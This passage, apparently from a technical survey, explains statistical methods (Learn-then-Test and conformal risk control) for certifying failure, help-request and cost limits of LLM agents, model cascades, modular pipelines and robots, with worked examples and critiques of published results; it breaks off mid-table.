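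With 100 settings, the correction D is 0.056 for 1,000 runs, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.0056 for 100,000. For 1,000 runs, D is larger than the 5% limit on unsafe actions. LTT does better with 1,000 runs. Using Bonferroni over 100 settings and δ = 0.1, it can certify a threshold with up to 29 unsafe runs.

LTT can also give the missing average guarantee. If the shop certifies a 4% limit at δ = 0.01, and hands everything to staff when no setting passes, its average unsafe rate is at most 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 4.96%. A setting then passes if it has at most 18 unsafe runs in 1,000. The bound D is looser because it uses Hoeffding's inequality.

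A better proof could reduce D, but only by a constant factor. For any m ≥ 4 and large enough n with ln m ≤ n, Aldirawi and colleagues construct a distribution on which CRC exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to √(ln m / n). This result applies only to CRC's rule, so another way of choosing a setting might do better.

### Rules that barely react to one run

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* takes a different approach, based on how much one run can change the choice of setting. Suppose a reference rule, applied to all n + 1 runs, has an expected loss of at most α − β. The user's actual rule sees only n runs. Its stability is defined by applying it n + 1 times, each time leaving out a different run and recording the loss on that run. The actual rule is β-stable if the average of these losses exceeds the reference rule's average loss by at most β in expectation.

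Because the runs are exchangeable, the average loss on the run left out has the same expectation as the loss on the next run. Therefore, the actual rule's expected loss is at most (α − β) + β = α. Ordinary CRC is the case β = 0, because its monotone loss ensures that leaving out a run and counting it as a failure never raises the loss on that run.

For other losses, the user has to show that β is small. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of λ, and the average loss crosses the limit with a slope of at least s, then β = L/(s(n + 1)). With L = 2, s = 0.5 and n = 199, β is 0.02. The average loss must also not come close to the limit before the crossing, because otherwise a single run could greatly change the chosen setting.

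The paper also treats the error rate among the cases that a system handles itself. As in the rewriting of group limits described earlier, a case outside the group, here one that the system passes to someone else, counts as a loss of α. For this loss,

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves, in the ranking of cases by confidence, when one case is left out. With α = 0.05, n = 999 and E[K] = 3, β is 0.0057.

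Turning this into a bound on the error rate among handled cases requires dividing β by the share of cases that the system handles. If it handles half, that error rate may exceed α by as much as 0.0114. The paper's accuracy bound omits this division.

K tends to be small when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can be large when the error rate stays close to α at every level of confidence. The paper suggests estimating E[K] by resampling the data. This is practical, but it makes the guarantee approximate unless the user also has a valid upper bound on E[K].

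### Using the rest of the limit

Even for monotone losses, CRC can be more cautious than necessary because it always assumes the worst loss for the next run. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* removes some of this excess caution using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis tested. When a rule keeps its expected loss at or below the limit α, its loss divided by α is an e-value. If the expected value of this e-value is below 1, the rule's expected loss is below the limit.

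The method is called recertification. For each possible next run, it adds the run to the calibration data, leaves out each of the n + 1 runs in turn, and sums the losses CRC would incur on the left-out runs. The total can't exceed (n + 1)α. Recertification divides any unused amount equally among the n + 1 runs, then picks the least cautious setting at which no possible next run's loss rises by more than its share. The new total still can't exceed (n + 1)α, so the new rule is valid. It is also never more cautious than CRC.

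In a small example from the paper, the limit is 0.5 and there are two calibration runs. A "high" run has loss 1 − λ and a "low" run has half that. When both calibration runs are low, CRC gives λ = 0.5, and a version with a sharper bound on the next loss gives 0.25. Suppose the next run is high. Setting λ by the sharper version from each pair of runs gives losses of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3 on the run left out. These total 1.35 out of an allowed 1.5, so each run's loss may rise by 0.05. A low next run doesn't tighten the limit on λ, so λ can fall to 0.2. Repeating this adjustment moves λ towards 0.125.

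When several monotone losses share a threshold, the user starts with the most cautious of the thresholds that CRC chooses for each loss separately. Recertification then computes how much of each risk's allowance is unused and accepts a lower threshold only if it stays within every allowance. Every limit still holds on average, without a correction for the number of risks. The method improves on the shared-threshold rule but doesn't resolve the conflict between safety and cost.

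The paper tested recertification with a single risk, on a classifier that could answer with one of 100 labels, a group of five, or all 100. Calibration used 50 images, and the results are averages over 300 splits.

| Limit | Risk under CRC | Risk after 500 rounds | Labels per answer under CRC | Labels per answer after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22% | 1.81% | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| 10% | 9.05% | 9.88% | 19.4 | 17.0 |
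| 15% | 14.21% | 14.96% | 10.8 | 8.9 |

The first 50 rounds produced at least 95% of the gain in a score that rewards correct and specific answers. The full 500 rounds took 3 to 140 milliseconds per test image. The method needs a list of every way the next run's loss could depend on the setting. This list is short for this classifier but could be very long for an agent with detailed cost losses.

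### Choosing between LTT and CRC

This comparison uses the 5% limit on unsafe actions, with δ = 0.1 for LTT. The last three rows assume 199 runs, a fine grid of thresholds and a true rate that falls continuously as the threshold rises. LTT tests the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious.

| | LTT | CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | All limits hold together on at least 90% of calibration draws | Each limit holds on average over calibration draws and the next run |
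| Assumption about runs | Independent, from one distribution | Exchangeable |
| Assumption about losses | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1, and monotone |
| Several conflicting risks | Yes | Only with extra structure or a correction |
| If nothing qualifies | No setting | The most cautious setting, which must meet the limit |
| Fewest clean runs for one setting | 45 | 19 |
| Unsafe runs allowed | 5 | 9 |
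| Average true unsafe rate | 3% | 5% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 6.4% | 46% |

An average guarantee is enough when the harm is proportional to the number of failures and the user can tolerate the higher failure rate that an unlucky calibration sample may produce. If each unsafe refund costs the shop $50, an average rate of 5% is enough to calculate the expected bill, even though the rate in a given year may be 4% or 7%. But if a payment provider closes the shop's account when the rate reaches 6%, the shop needs LTT or a much lower average limit.

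For rare failures, CRC also needs only modestly less data than LTT. It requires at least 1/α − 1 clean runs, compared with about 2.3/α for LTT at δ = 0.1. For a limit of one in a thousand, that means 999 clean runs instead of 2,302.

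## How is a whole agent run treated as one data point?

LTT and CRC both depend on n, the number of calibration items. Each item should be a whole run, because steps in the same run depend on one another. If each run of the refund agent takes 20 steps, such as looking up an order, checking the returns policy and issuing a payment, then 200 runs contain 4,000 steps. Here n is 200, and setting it to 4,000 would break the guarantee.

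### Why steps cannot count separately

If the agent opens the wrong customer's record at step 3, most of the later steps will be wrong too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related pattern called self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when it can see its earlier ones. It estimates from annotated failures on three agent benchmarks that about 20% of those on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop looked like this. These figures are rough because whether a single step was correct is often a matter of judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the agent reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Those turns are part of one failure, whether a reviewer labels them as errors or as harmless.

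Suppose just over 5% of an agent's 20-step runs go wrong at the first step and stay wrong, and all other runs are clean. The failure rate per step is then also just over 5%. Three clean runs provide 60 clean steps, more than the 45 clean items that a 5% limit requires at δ = 0.1. But the agent completes three clean runs with probability of about 0.95³, so a test that counts steps separately would wrongly certify it about 86% of the time instead of at most 10%.

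Each data point is the record of a complete run, which contains the request, every action, every observation, and the final result. The loss is a fixed function of this record, so independent runs have independent losses and exchangeable runs have exchangeable losses. The proofs for LTT and CRC use no other property of the runs, so they hold however strongly the steps within a run depend on one another. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) states for CRC that each action may depend on everything earlier in its run, and that only the complete runs have to be exchangeable.

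### What makes runs comparable

Calibration runs and deployment runs must meet three conditions.

- **Same source of tasks.** The requests must come from the same distribution. Test cases that developers wrote by hand don't meet this condition, even if they are harder than real requests on average.
- **Same agent version.** The version includes the model, prompt, tools, sampling temperature and any limit on the number of steps. The agent may behave randomly, as long as it uses the same random mechanism in both settings.
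- **No memory between runs.** If the agent saves notes after each run, its 200th run depends on the previous 199 and comes from a different distribution than its first.

The last condition also applies to the environment. If one run renames a test account that the next run needs, the next run may fail as a result. The shop should restore its test systems to the same state before every run.

An agent that needs memory can start each run from a fixed copy of it. Otherwise, the shop can use a larger data point, such as everything that happens with one customer in a month, as long as memory doesn't pass between customers. The sample size n is then the number of customers instead of the number of runs.

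### Repeated attempts and shared websites

Runs also depend on one another when they share a task. Suppose a developer runs an agent five times on each of nine tasks, 45 runs in all. If the agent always fails some tasks and always completes the others, the repeat attempts add no information. Such an agent could fail just over 5% of tasks and still have about a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of completing all 45 runs.

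For less extreme cases, a standard formula gives the approximate number of independent runs that k attempts at each of N tasks are worth:

Nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the losses of two attempts at the same task. With 100 tasks, ten attempts at each and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 182. This is useful for planning, but a p-value computed with n = 182 isn't guaranteed to be valid.

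One valid method is to pick one attempt per task at random and discard the rest. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) proposes this kind of subsampling for data such as several measurements on each patient, and recommends repeating it with different random picks. For agent runs, another valid method is to average the losses within each task and compute the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value from these averages, with n equal to the number of tasks. More attempts per task make each average more precise but don't increase n.

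Whether shared websites reduce the sample size depends on where the agent will be deployed. Suppose a web agent's 1,000 calibration runs cover 20 websites. If it will be deployed on those 20, and the developer picks each run's site at random in the same proportions as in deployment, the runs are independent draws and n is 1,000. If it will be deployed on new websites, the sample is only 20 sites, too few to certify a 5% limit at δ = 0.1 even if no run fails. The same distinction applies to users. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists separate methods for predicting another observation from a known group and one from a new group.

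The advantage of repeated attempts is that they show how failures are spread across tasks. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses independent repeated measurements to control how much the error rate varies between inputs, which a guarantee on the average alone cannot do. If an agent fails a given task with probability r, two independent attempts both fail with probability r², so the share of tasks on which both fail estimates the average of r². If that average is at most 1%, the agent can have a failure rate of 50% or more on at most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of tasks. If we knew only that the average failure rate was 5%, up to 10% of tasks could have a failure rate that high.

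### Losses for a whole run

Each of the refund agent's three risks needs a rule that converts a complete run into one number. For a run with T steps, let u_t be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let c_t be the cost of step t in dollars.

| Risk | Loss for the run |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action | the largest of u₁, …, u_T, which is 1 if any step is unsafe |
| Task failure | 1 if the request is unresolved at the end, otherwise 0 |
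| Cost | (c₁ + … + c_T)/20, with anything above 1 counting as 1 |

The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of statistical method. If the shop used the share of unsafe steps as its loss, an agent that made one wrong payment in every 20-step run would have a risk of 5% and meet the limit. The same agent has a risk of 100% under the rule in the table.

Opoku and Banahene allow reviewers to grade each step between 0 and 1, and combine the grades into a run loss of 1 − (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)…(1 − u_T). This equals the largest grade when every grade is 0 or 1, and otherwise lies between the largest grade and the sum. Twenty steps graded 0.05 each give a run loss of 0.64, which means that many small doubts can count as a serious failure. A user who doesn't want this can use the largest grade instead, which is 0.05 here.

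### Failures that the final answer hides

Many systems let an agent finish, score its final answer and accept the run only if the score is good enough. Let A be 1 if the system accepts the run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed, for example because the agent relied on the wrong document. A run fails if either V or U is 1. Opoku and Banahene split the rate of accepted failures into two parts:

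P(accepted and failed) = E[AV] + E[A(1 − V)U].

The failure indicator equals V + (1 − V)U because an earlier failure changes it only when the final answer looks right. Multiplying by A and taking expectations proves the result.

Suppose the shop accepts 800 of 1,000 runs. Of those 800, 24 have a visibly wrong final answer, and another 40 end with a correct-looking confirmation even though the agent opened another customer's records along the way. Accepted failures therefore make up 6.4% of all runs, but a check of final answers finds only 2.4%. More data would not close this gap, because the check doesn't cover what the agent did before its final answer.

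Strictly, only the loss has to take the earlier steps into account, though Opoku and Banahene conclude that the score must. If reviewers label the complete calibration runs, LTT and CRC remain valid even with a score that uses only the final answer, because the guarantee comes from the labels. Such a score will accept many runs with hidden failures, so the method will have to set a stricter threshold or refuse to certify any. A score based on the whole run can make the system more useful.

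Rejecting a run at the end also can't undo what the agent has already done. If it paid the wrong account at step 12, the money is gone even if the shop rejects the final message, but the loss for accepted failures is zero because A = 0. For irreversible actions, the loss must count failures even in rejected runs, and the system needs a check before the action.

### Accepted and failed, or failed given accepted

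The rate of accepted failures has all runs in its denominator. A user who relies on accepted runs may care more about the failure rate among those runs alone. The two are related by

P(failed given accepted) = P(accepted and failed) / P(accepted).

If the system accepts only 20% of runs, a 5% limit on accepted failures allows a 25% failure rate among the accepted ones.

| Share of runs accepted | Failure rate among accepted runs under a 5% joint limit | Total runs needed, on average, to collect 45 accepted runs |
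|---|---|---|
| 80% | up to 6.25% | 56 |
| 50% | up to 10% | 90 |
| 20% | up to 25% | 225 |
| 5% | up to 100% | 900 |

The joint rate determines the number of accepted failures per 1,000 requests. The conditional rate determines how far someone can trust an accepted run, and a system can't improve it just by accepting fewer runs at random.

CRC suits the joint rate because accepting fewer runs can only lower it. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the conditional rate is harder to certify because its denominator is random. The conditional rate can also rise when a stricter threshold removes mostly good runs.

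LTT can test the conditional rate by counting only the accepted runs, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did for their image classifier. If the system accepts n_A calibration runs at a fixed threshold and k of those fail, the exact binomial p-value is P(Bin(n_A, α) ≤ k). Once we know which runs the system accepted, each accepted run still fails independently with the same conditional probability. The p-value is therefore valid for every value of n_A, and so it is valid overall even though n_A is random. The shop can also keep collecting runs until it has 45 accepted ones, provided it decides when to stop without looking at the failures.

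Suppose the agent has 1,000 runs, 200 are accepted, and 10 of those fail. The joint failure rate is 10/1,000, or 1%, so the agent easily passes a test of the 5% joint limit. The measured conditional failure rate is 10/200, or 5%, which gives a p-value of about 0.58 against a 5% limit, so the agent fails that test. To pass it at δ = 0.1, the agent could have at most 5 failures among the 200 accepted runs.

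*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies such a test to a whole pipeline that generates answers to mathematics problems, translates them into the formal language Lean, searches for proofs and selects an answer. The test uses only how many answers were accepted and how many of those were wrong. To handle several thresholds, the user can apply a Bonferroni correction or choose one threshold on separate development data. With the second method, the pipeline obtained a certificate on 12 of 20 random partitions.

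A guarantee that holds on average often lets a user accept more answers. *LEC* (2025) controls the conditional error rate using constraints on expected values. With Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, its accepted answers had an error rate of 9.87%, compared with 8.78% for a method using exact binomial confidence bounds at the same limit. A third method, with looser confidence bounds, found no usable threshold. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) offers separate finite-sample guarantees for the joint and conditional risks, and covers losses that take any value in a range.

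### Certifying every step instead

A developer could certify each step separately and combine the results. By the union bound, the probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the steps' individual probabilities. To keep the risk of a 20-step run within 5%, the developer can limit the risk of each step to 0.25%.

At δ = 0.1, certifying a 0.25% limit on each of the 20 steps takes ln 0.1/ln 0.9975, or 920, examples of each step with no failures. Each run contains one example of each step, so the developer needs 920 runs, compared with 45 for a 5% limit on the whole run. As with several risks, the developer doesn't have to divide δ among the 20 limits if it tests them all jointly. Separate certificates for each step do require dividing δ, which raises the minimum to 2,117 runs.

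If every step in the 920 runs was clean, every run was clean, so the direct test certifies that at most 0.25% of whole runs are unsafe. The step-by-step method certifies only a 5% limit from the same records.

The difference is just as large when some runs fail. With 1,000 runs, the direct test of the 5% limit can pass with up to 40 unsafe runs. The step-by-step test cannot pass with even one unsafe action at any of the 20 steps, because one failure gives a p-value of about 0.29 when testing that step's 0.25% limit.

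Assuming that the steps fail independently would raise the limit per step only from 0.25% to 0.256%. The union bound is loose mainly when several steps fail in the same runs. The limit per step also depends on the maximum number of steps. If a run can take 50 steps, each step may fail in at most 0.1% of runs.

Step certificates are still useful when different suppliers provide the parts of a system, or when the developer wants to know which part to repair. They are most practical for pipelines with a few fixed stages.

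### One threshold for a whole pipeline

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) combines the stages before calibration. Each stage k gives an item a score s_k, which is higher for more unusual results. All of an item's scores are at or below a common threshold q exactly when the largest one is, so Kotte chooses one threshold from the largest scores of the calibration items. If the items are exchangeable, all stages of the next item fall within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration draws. This guarantee doesn't require dividing α among the stages. Calibrating three stages separately at 90% would guarantee only 70% for all three together.

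The experiment used a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to known entities and assigns each a type. With 1,000 calibration items and a 90% target, the new method kept all three stages within their thresholds on 96.4% of test items. The figure was 93.4% when a Bonferroni correction divided α among the stages, and 86.5% when each stage had its own 90% threshold. With an 80% target, the new method reached only 76.6%.

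The scores are a more serious concern because, as the paper defines them, they depend on the probability of the tag the model predicted and on the entity it ranked first, rather than on the correct tag and entity. An item can therefore count as covered because the model was confident, even if its prediction was wrong. The theorem holds for these scores, but it doesn't limit the pipeline's errors. That would require scores based on the true labels.

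### Conformal cascades

In a cascade, a cheap model handles each question first and passes the hard ones to a more expensive model. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses sets of possible answers to decide when to pass a question on. Each model answers the question 16 times. Calibration determines how often an answer must appear to enter the model's set, so that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the set has exactly one member, the cascade accepts that answer; otherwise, it passes the question to the next model.

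For example, suppose answer A appears 10 times, B 4 times, and C and D once each. If an answer must appear at least 8 times to be in the set, the set is {A} and the cascade accepts A. If 4 times is enough, the set is {A, B} and the cascade passes the question on.

With K models, the probability of accepting a wrong answer is at most Kα. If a wrong answer is accepted from model k, that model's set omitted the correct answer. This happens with probability at most α for each model, so the union bound gives at most Kα across all K models. The proof assumes the next question is exchangeable with each model's calibration data.

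Dou and colleagues also give a tighter bound of α, but it assumes without proof that each model's sets are as reliable on the questions where the cascade stops as they are overall. Calibration doesn't ensure this. With two models and α = 10%, the first could accept a wrong answer on 10% of questions and the second on a different 10%, for a total of 20%.

The researchers tested two-model cascades from four model families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. With Llama models and α = 10%, the final set omitted the correct answer on 13.0% of questions in the medical test MedMCQA and 12.4% in the science test ARC-Challenge. Both rates are above α but below the proven limit of 20%. On the harder test MMLU-Pro, the rate was zero, but the small model's median set contained all ten options, so the small model never accepted an answer.

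The method was more accurate than the best simple cascade in 49 of 72 combinations of benchmark and model family, tied in 6 and was less accurate in 17. Dou and colleagues used the test data to choose each method's best configuration, so these results don't show what accuracy a user would get with settings chosen in advance.

If even the last model's set has several answers, the cascade returns that model's most frequent answer without counting it as accepted. The bound doesn't cover errors in these answers. With Phi models on the exam collection AGI-Eval, the small model's set never narrowed to one answer, and the cascade's accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 51.0% for always using the larger model.

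### Adding up errors by stage

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the union bound. A cascade accepts each question at most once, so the probability of accepting a wrong answer is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions. A stage's contribution is the share of all questions that it accepts and answers wrongly. If it accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 wrong, it contributes 2%, although its error rate among accepted answers is 20%.

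The user chooses the confidence thresholds on separate data and divides the total limit α into stage limits α₁, …, α_K. Stage k passes its check if

(m_k + 1)/(n_k + 1) ≤ α_k,

where m_k is the number of accepted errors at that stage among n_k certification questions. The user deploys the cascade only if every stage passes.

Like the CRC proof, this one pools the certification questions with the next question. If a stage passes when any one of these n_k + 1 questions is left out and counted as an error, they contain at most (n_k + 1)α_k errors in total. By exchangeability, the next question's expected loss is then at most α_k, with a failed check counting as zero loss. Summing these bounds over the stages gives α. The loss doesn't need to be monotone because the thresholds are already fixed. The bound averages over all cases, including those in which the user doesn't deploy the cascade, so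 it doesn't separately limit the error rate of cascades that pass.

The experiments used three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. The main comparison set the limit at a very loose 45%. At this limit, the cascade had fewer accepted errors than one checked only as a whole: 16.7% against 18.0% on the knowledge test MMLU, 23.7% against 25.3% on the arithmetic test GSM8K, and 35.0% against 37.0% on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. But the 9-billion-parameter model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three tests. On GSM8K, it answered 86.7% of questions correctly, compared with 75.3% for the cascade.

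The MMLU certification and test questions also probably differed systematically, which would violate exchangeability. The stages' accepted errors add up to about 40% of questions in the certification samples but only 16.7% in the test sample. Each sample had at least 300 questions, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Separate stage limits can also reject a cascade that is good enough overall. On GSM8K with a 25% limit, the stages' corrected error rates added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the third stage's rate of 3.12% exceeded its limit of 3.07%. A single check of the total would have passed the cascade, though the stage checks did show which stage to adjust.

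### Certifying an agent made of separate modules

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, considers modules that their owners have already calibrated separately and that the user can't recalibrate together. Each module outputs a set of possible labels, and a run counts as missed if any module's set omits the true label. For two modules with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of missed runs is exactly

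p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂,

where q₁₂ is the share of runs that both miss. The union bound leaves out q₁₂, so it is loosest when the same runs are hard for both modules.

With three or more modules, subtracting the overlap of every pair can give too low a result. If three modules all miss the same 4% of runs, their rates add up to 12%, and subtracting three overlaps of 4% gives zero. Li's bound subtracts only the overlaps on a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the modules without forming a loop. Here the tree has two links, so the bound is 12% − 8% = 4%, which is exactly the share of runs that at least one module misses. The bound holds in general because, when modules are added one at a time along the tree, each new module adds at most the runs that it misses and its neighbour in the tree does not.

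To turn this into a certificate for two modules, the user audits independent new runs, computes upper confidence bounds on p₁ and p₂, and subtracts a lower confidence bound on q₁₂ from their sum. If the user can see both modules' results on every run, the run-level test is simpler. The user counts the runs with any miss and computes one exact binomial upper bound.

Li compared both methods, using six language models and two datasets, on an agent that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. The separate guarantees for the two modules added up to a limit of 10%.

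| Method | Average upper bound on missed runs |
|---|---|
| Sum of the modules' guarantees | 10.0% |
| Separate bounds minus the certified overlap | 9.9% |
| Direct count of missed runs | 8.6% |

The 10% limit holds only on average over calibration draws, while the other two bounds apply to the particular calibrated agents in the audit, with 95% confidence. The audits used 3,500 runs for one dataset and 1,376 for the other. With only 397 and 109 runs, the direct bound averaged 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% limit that needed no audit. An audit can certify overlap only if it includes at least one run that both modules miss. If this happens in 0.1% of runs, the user needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

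Overlap can also come from how the labels are defined. In Li's original design, the second module's label was another name for the first module's, so the two almost always failed together, and the average correlation between their misses was 0.78. When the second module had a separate task, the average correlation fell to 0.30, and on one of the two datasets it was close to zero.

Li split each dataset into calibration and audit runs in five different ways, so many runs appeared in several audits. Pooling the five audits would have counted those runs more than once, so Li computed a separate bound for each split at an error level of 1% and averaged the five bounds. By the union bound, all five bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%, even though the audits overlap.

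## What has been certified in agents and robots so far?

Researchers have used these methods to decide when a robot should ask for help, when a planner should decline a mission and when a language model can ignore another model. Most of these studies certify a limit on one kind of error but only measure the loss of usefulness. A limit on that loss also matters, because a robot that asks for help at every step can avoid nearly all mistakes and still be of little use.

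### Deciding when a robot asks

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, developed a method that can limit both mistakes and requests for help. In one task, a robot arm sorts objects into bins that a person has started to fill. A carrot might belong with the vegetables or with the orange things. A prediction model gives each of the person's possible intentions a confidence score, and the robot keeps those that score at least λ. If the kept intentions all lead to the same action, the robot performs it. If they lead to different actions, the robot asks the person. If no intention scores high enough, the robot stops and the task fails.

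The method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), adjusts λ and a temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its confidence. With 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures, there are 10,000 settings. RCIP can limit two losses:

- **Missed action:** 1 if the right action is not among those the robot considers, otherwise 0.
- **Help:** 1 if the robot asks the person, otherwise 0.

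RCIP uses Learn-then-Test with Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values, takes the larger of the two p-values, and tests settings in sequences from several starting points. Fixed sequence testing must stop at the first failure for its guarantee to hold, but the update rule printed in the paper omits this stop.

### From one decision to a whole task

When a task requires a series of decisions, RCIP treats the whole task as one data point and counts a miss if the right action is missing at any step. Each task's single score is the lowest confidence the model gives to the right action at any step, much as Kotte used each item's largest score. In deployment, the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing what comes next.

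In the calibration scenarios, the robot has acted correctly at every earlier step. The situations in them therefore don't depend on λ, and the same 400 scenarios can be used for all 10,000 settings. But a robot that makes a mistake in deployment may reach situations that the scenarios don't cover, and it might then ask for help far more often than in the calibration data.

Lidard and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the robot asks for help in every task where it makes a mistake. By the union bound, the robot then asks for help in at most a share α₁ + α₂ of tasks, where α₁ is the limit on missed actions and α₂ is the calibrated limit on help. If α₁ is 15%, the user must set α₂ to 25% to keep help within 40% of tasks, and this method can't certify that the robot asks for help in 15% of tasks or fewer.

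The correction loosens the limit considerably. Suppose the robot asks for help in 27% of 400 calibration scenarios. With δ = 0.01 and one setting fixed in advance, the limit on the help rate is about 33% for tasks without mistakes, and therefore about 48% overall.

### Results in simulation and with real arms

The experiments used δ = 0.01 and 400 calibration scenarios for each task. In the first simulation, two vehicles had to pass through five narrow hallways without meeting in the same one. In the second, a robot moved around a home with a simulated person who walked from object to object. The other two tasks used real robot arms and GPT-4V, a general-purpose model for images and text that was not trained for either task.

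The table compares RCIP with KnowNo, an earlier conformal method that keeps the temperature fixed.

| Task | Limit on missed actions | Success with no help | Success with RCIP | Help rate, RCIP | Help rate, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways, simulated | 15% | 59% | 86% | 27% | 58% |
| Home, simulated | 15% | 61% | 86% | 0% | 58% |
| Sorting with one arm | 25% | 58% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
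| Sorting with two arms | 25% | 40% | 75% | 85% | 93% |

KnowNo's success rates were within two percentage points of RCIP's. The help rate also depended on the prediction model. In the hallways, it fell from 27% to 4% with a better model and to zero with one that was always right. With the real arms, the robots asked for help so often under both methods that they had little autonomy.

Some of the help rates are hard to explain. In the simulated home, RCIP succeeded 25 percentage points more often than a robot that never asks, although its help rate rounds to zero. Even if the robot asked in 0.5% of steps, it would ask in at most 3% of these six-step tasks. For sorting with one arm, the paper gives a help rate of 93% per step and 87% per task, which is impossible if a task counts as helped when the robot asks at any step.

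A simpler rule, under which the robot asks for help whenever the model's confidence is spread too widely, has no guarantee but did better on one measure. With two arms, the robot chose correctly in 94% of tasks and asked for help in 88%, only three percentage points more than with RCIP.

The certificate also covers only the choice of action. When the researchers ran 30 of the two-arm tasks, RCIP's robot completed only 67% of them, because the arms sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

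The paper states no help limit for any of these results. It tests joint limits on missed actions and help only for the hallways, where it maps how many settings pass at each pair of limits. As the limits become stricter, fewer settings pass, until none do.

### An expert for single actions

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) have the robot pass individual actions to an expert instead of asking what the person wants. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Their version also looks up similar expert demonstrations. A small extra network estimates how far the model's next action is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, an expert chooses that action, and then the model continues. In the experiments, the expert was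 a separately trained policy.

Each run is a complete simulated task, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, and the only certified loss is task failure. Liu and colleagues used Learn-then-Test with δ = 0.05, exact binomial p-values and a Bonferroni correction for ten thresholds, then chose the passing threshold that needed the least help. Because the threshold affects what happens later in a task, they had to run all 200 calibration tasks for each threshold, 2,000 runs in total.

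They tested three models on the four parts of LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The table averages over the four parts.

| Model | Success without expert | Success with expert | Actions chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The timing of requests for help mattered, since π₀-FAST succeeded in only 65.5% of tasks when it received the same amount of help at random moments. More calibration data also reduced the need for help, because a larger sample lets less cautious thresholds pass. The expert chose 55.1% of π₀-FAST's actions with 50 calibration runs and 45.9% with 400, while success stayed at about 72%.

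The system met its target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type. In the other, it succeeded in 78.9% of tasks against a target of 80%, a shortfall within the measurement error for about 1,000 test runs.

### More failures than the tests should allow

In both studies, the robots failed more often in testing than one would expect from the certification rule. With 400 scenarios and δ = 0.01, RCIP can certify the 15% limit only if the robot misses the right action in at most about 10% of calibration scenarios, and the 25% limit only if it does so in at most about 19%. The failure rates in the experiments were 14% in both simulations, and 24% and 25% with the real arms. A setting with a true rate of 14% would pass the 15% test in only about 2% of calibration draws.

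A likely explanation is that, according to the paper's table captions, the comparison holds the rate of missed actions fixed across methods. The results probably show how much help each method needs at the same failure rate, rather than how certified settings perform.

The results reported by Liu and colleagues are harder to explain. For an 80% success target, their rule allows at most 25 failures in 200 calibration runs (12.5%), but the chosen π₀-FAST policies failed in 17% to 21% of test runs. With 50 calibration runs, the rule allows at most two failures, but the chosen policies failed in 16% to 21% of test runs. A policy with a true failure rate of 16% would pass the 50-run calibration check less than 1% of the time.

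The calibration tasks may have been easier than the test tasks, since the two sets came from different demonstrations. The published algorithm also has no step for when no threshold passes, so some of the policies may have had no certificate.

### Declining a task

A system can also avoid errors by refusing a task. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) builds controllers for a simulated vehicle from written requirements such as "stay in the blue region until reaching the brown region". A language model translates each requirement into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time. A standard algorithm then builds a controller that provably obeys the resulting formula, even if the translation is wrong.

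The method prompts the language model for ten translations, groups those with the same meaning, and ranks the groups by size. It then joins the top k meanings with "and". The controller must satisfy all of them, so it will satisfy the intended requirement if any one of them is right. A larger k makes it more likely that the right meaning is included, but it can also make the combined formula impossible to satisfy. If the algorithm can't build a controller, the system declines the task.

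Bayat and Jungers limit only one risk, the share of requirements for which the system issues a controller based on a formula that does not guarantee the intended behaviour. They choose k by conformal risk control, which requires that the loss never increase as k grows. A larger k can only make the formula stricter. They also require the system to decline at every larger k once it has failed to build a controller, so that a controller can't reappear and raise the loss.

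Calibration used 300 requirements and testing used 826. Each requirement appeared in several wordings, which counted together as one data point.

| Method | Controllers based on a wrong formula, share of all requirements | Controllers issued |
|---|---|---|
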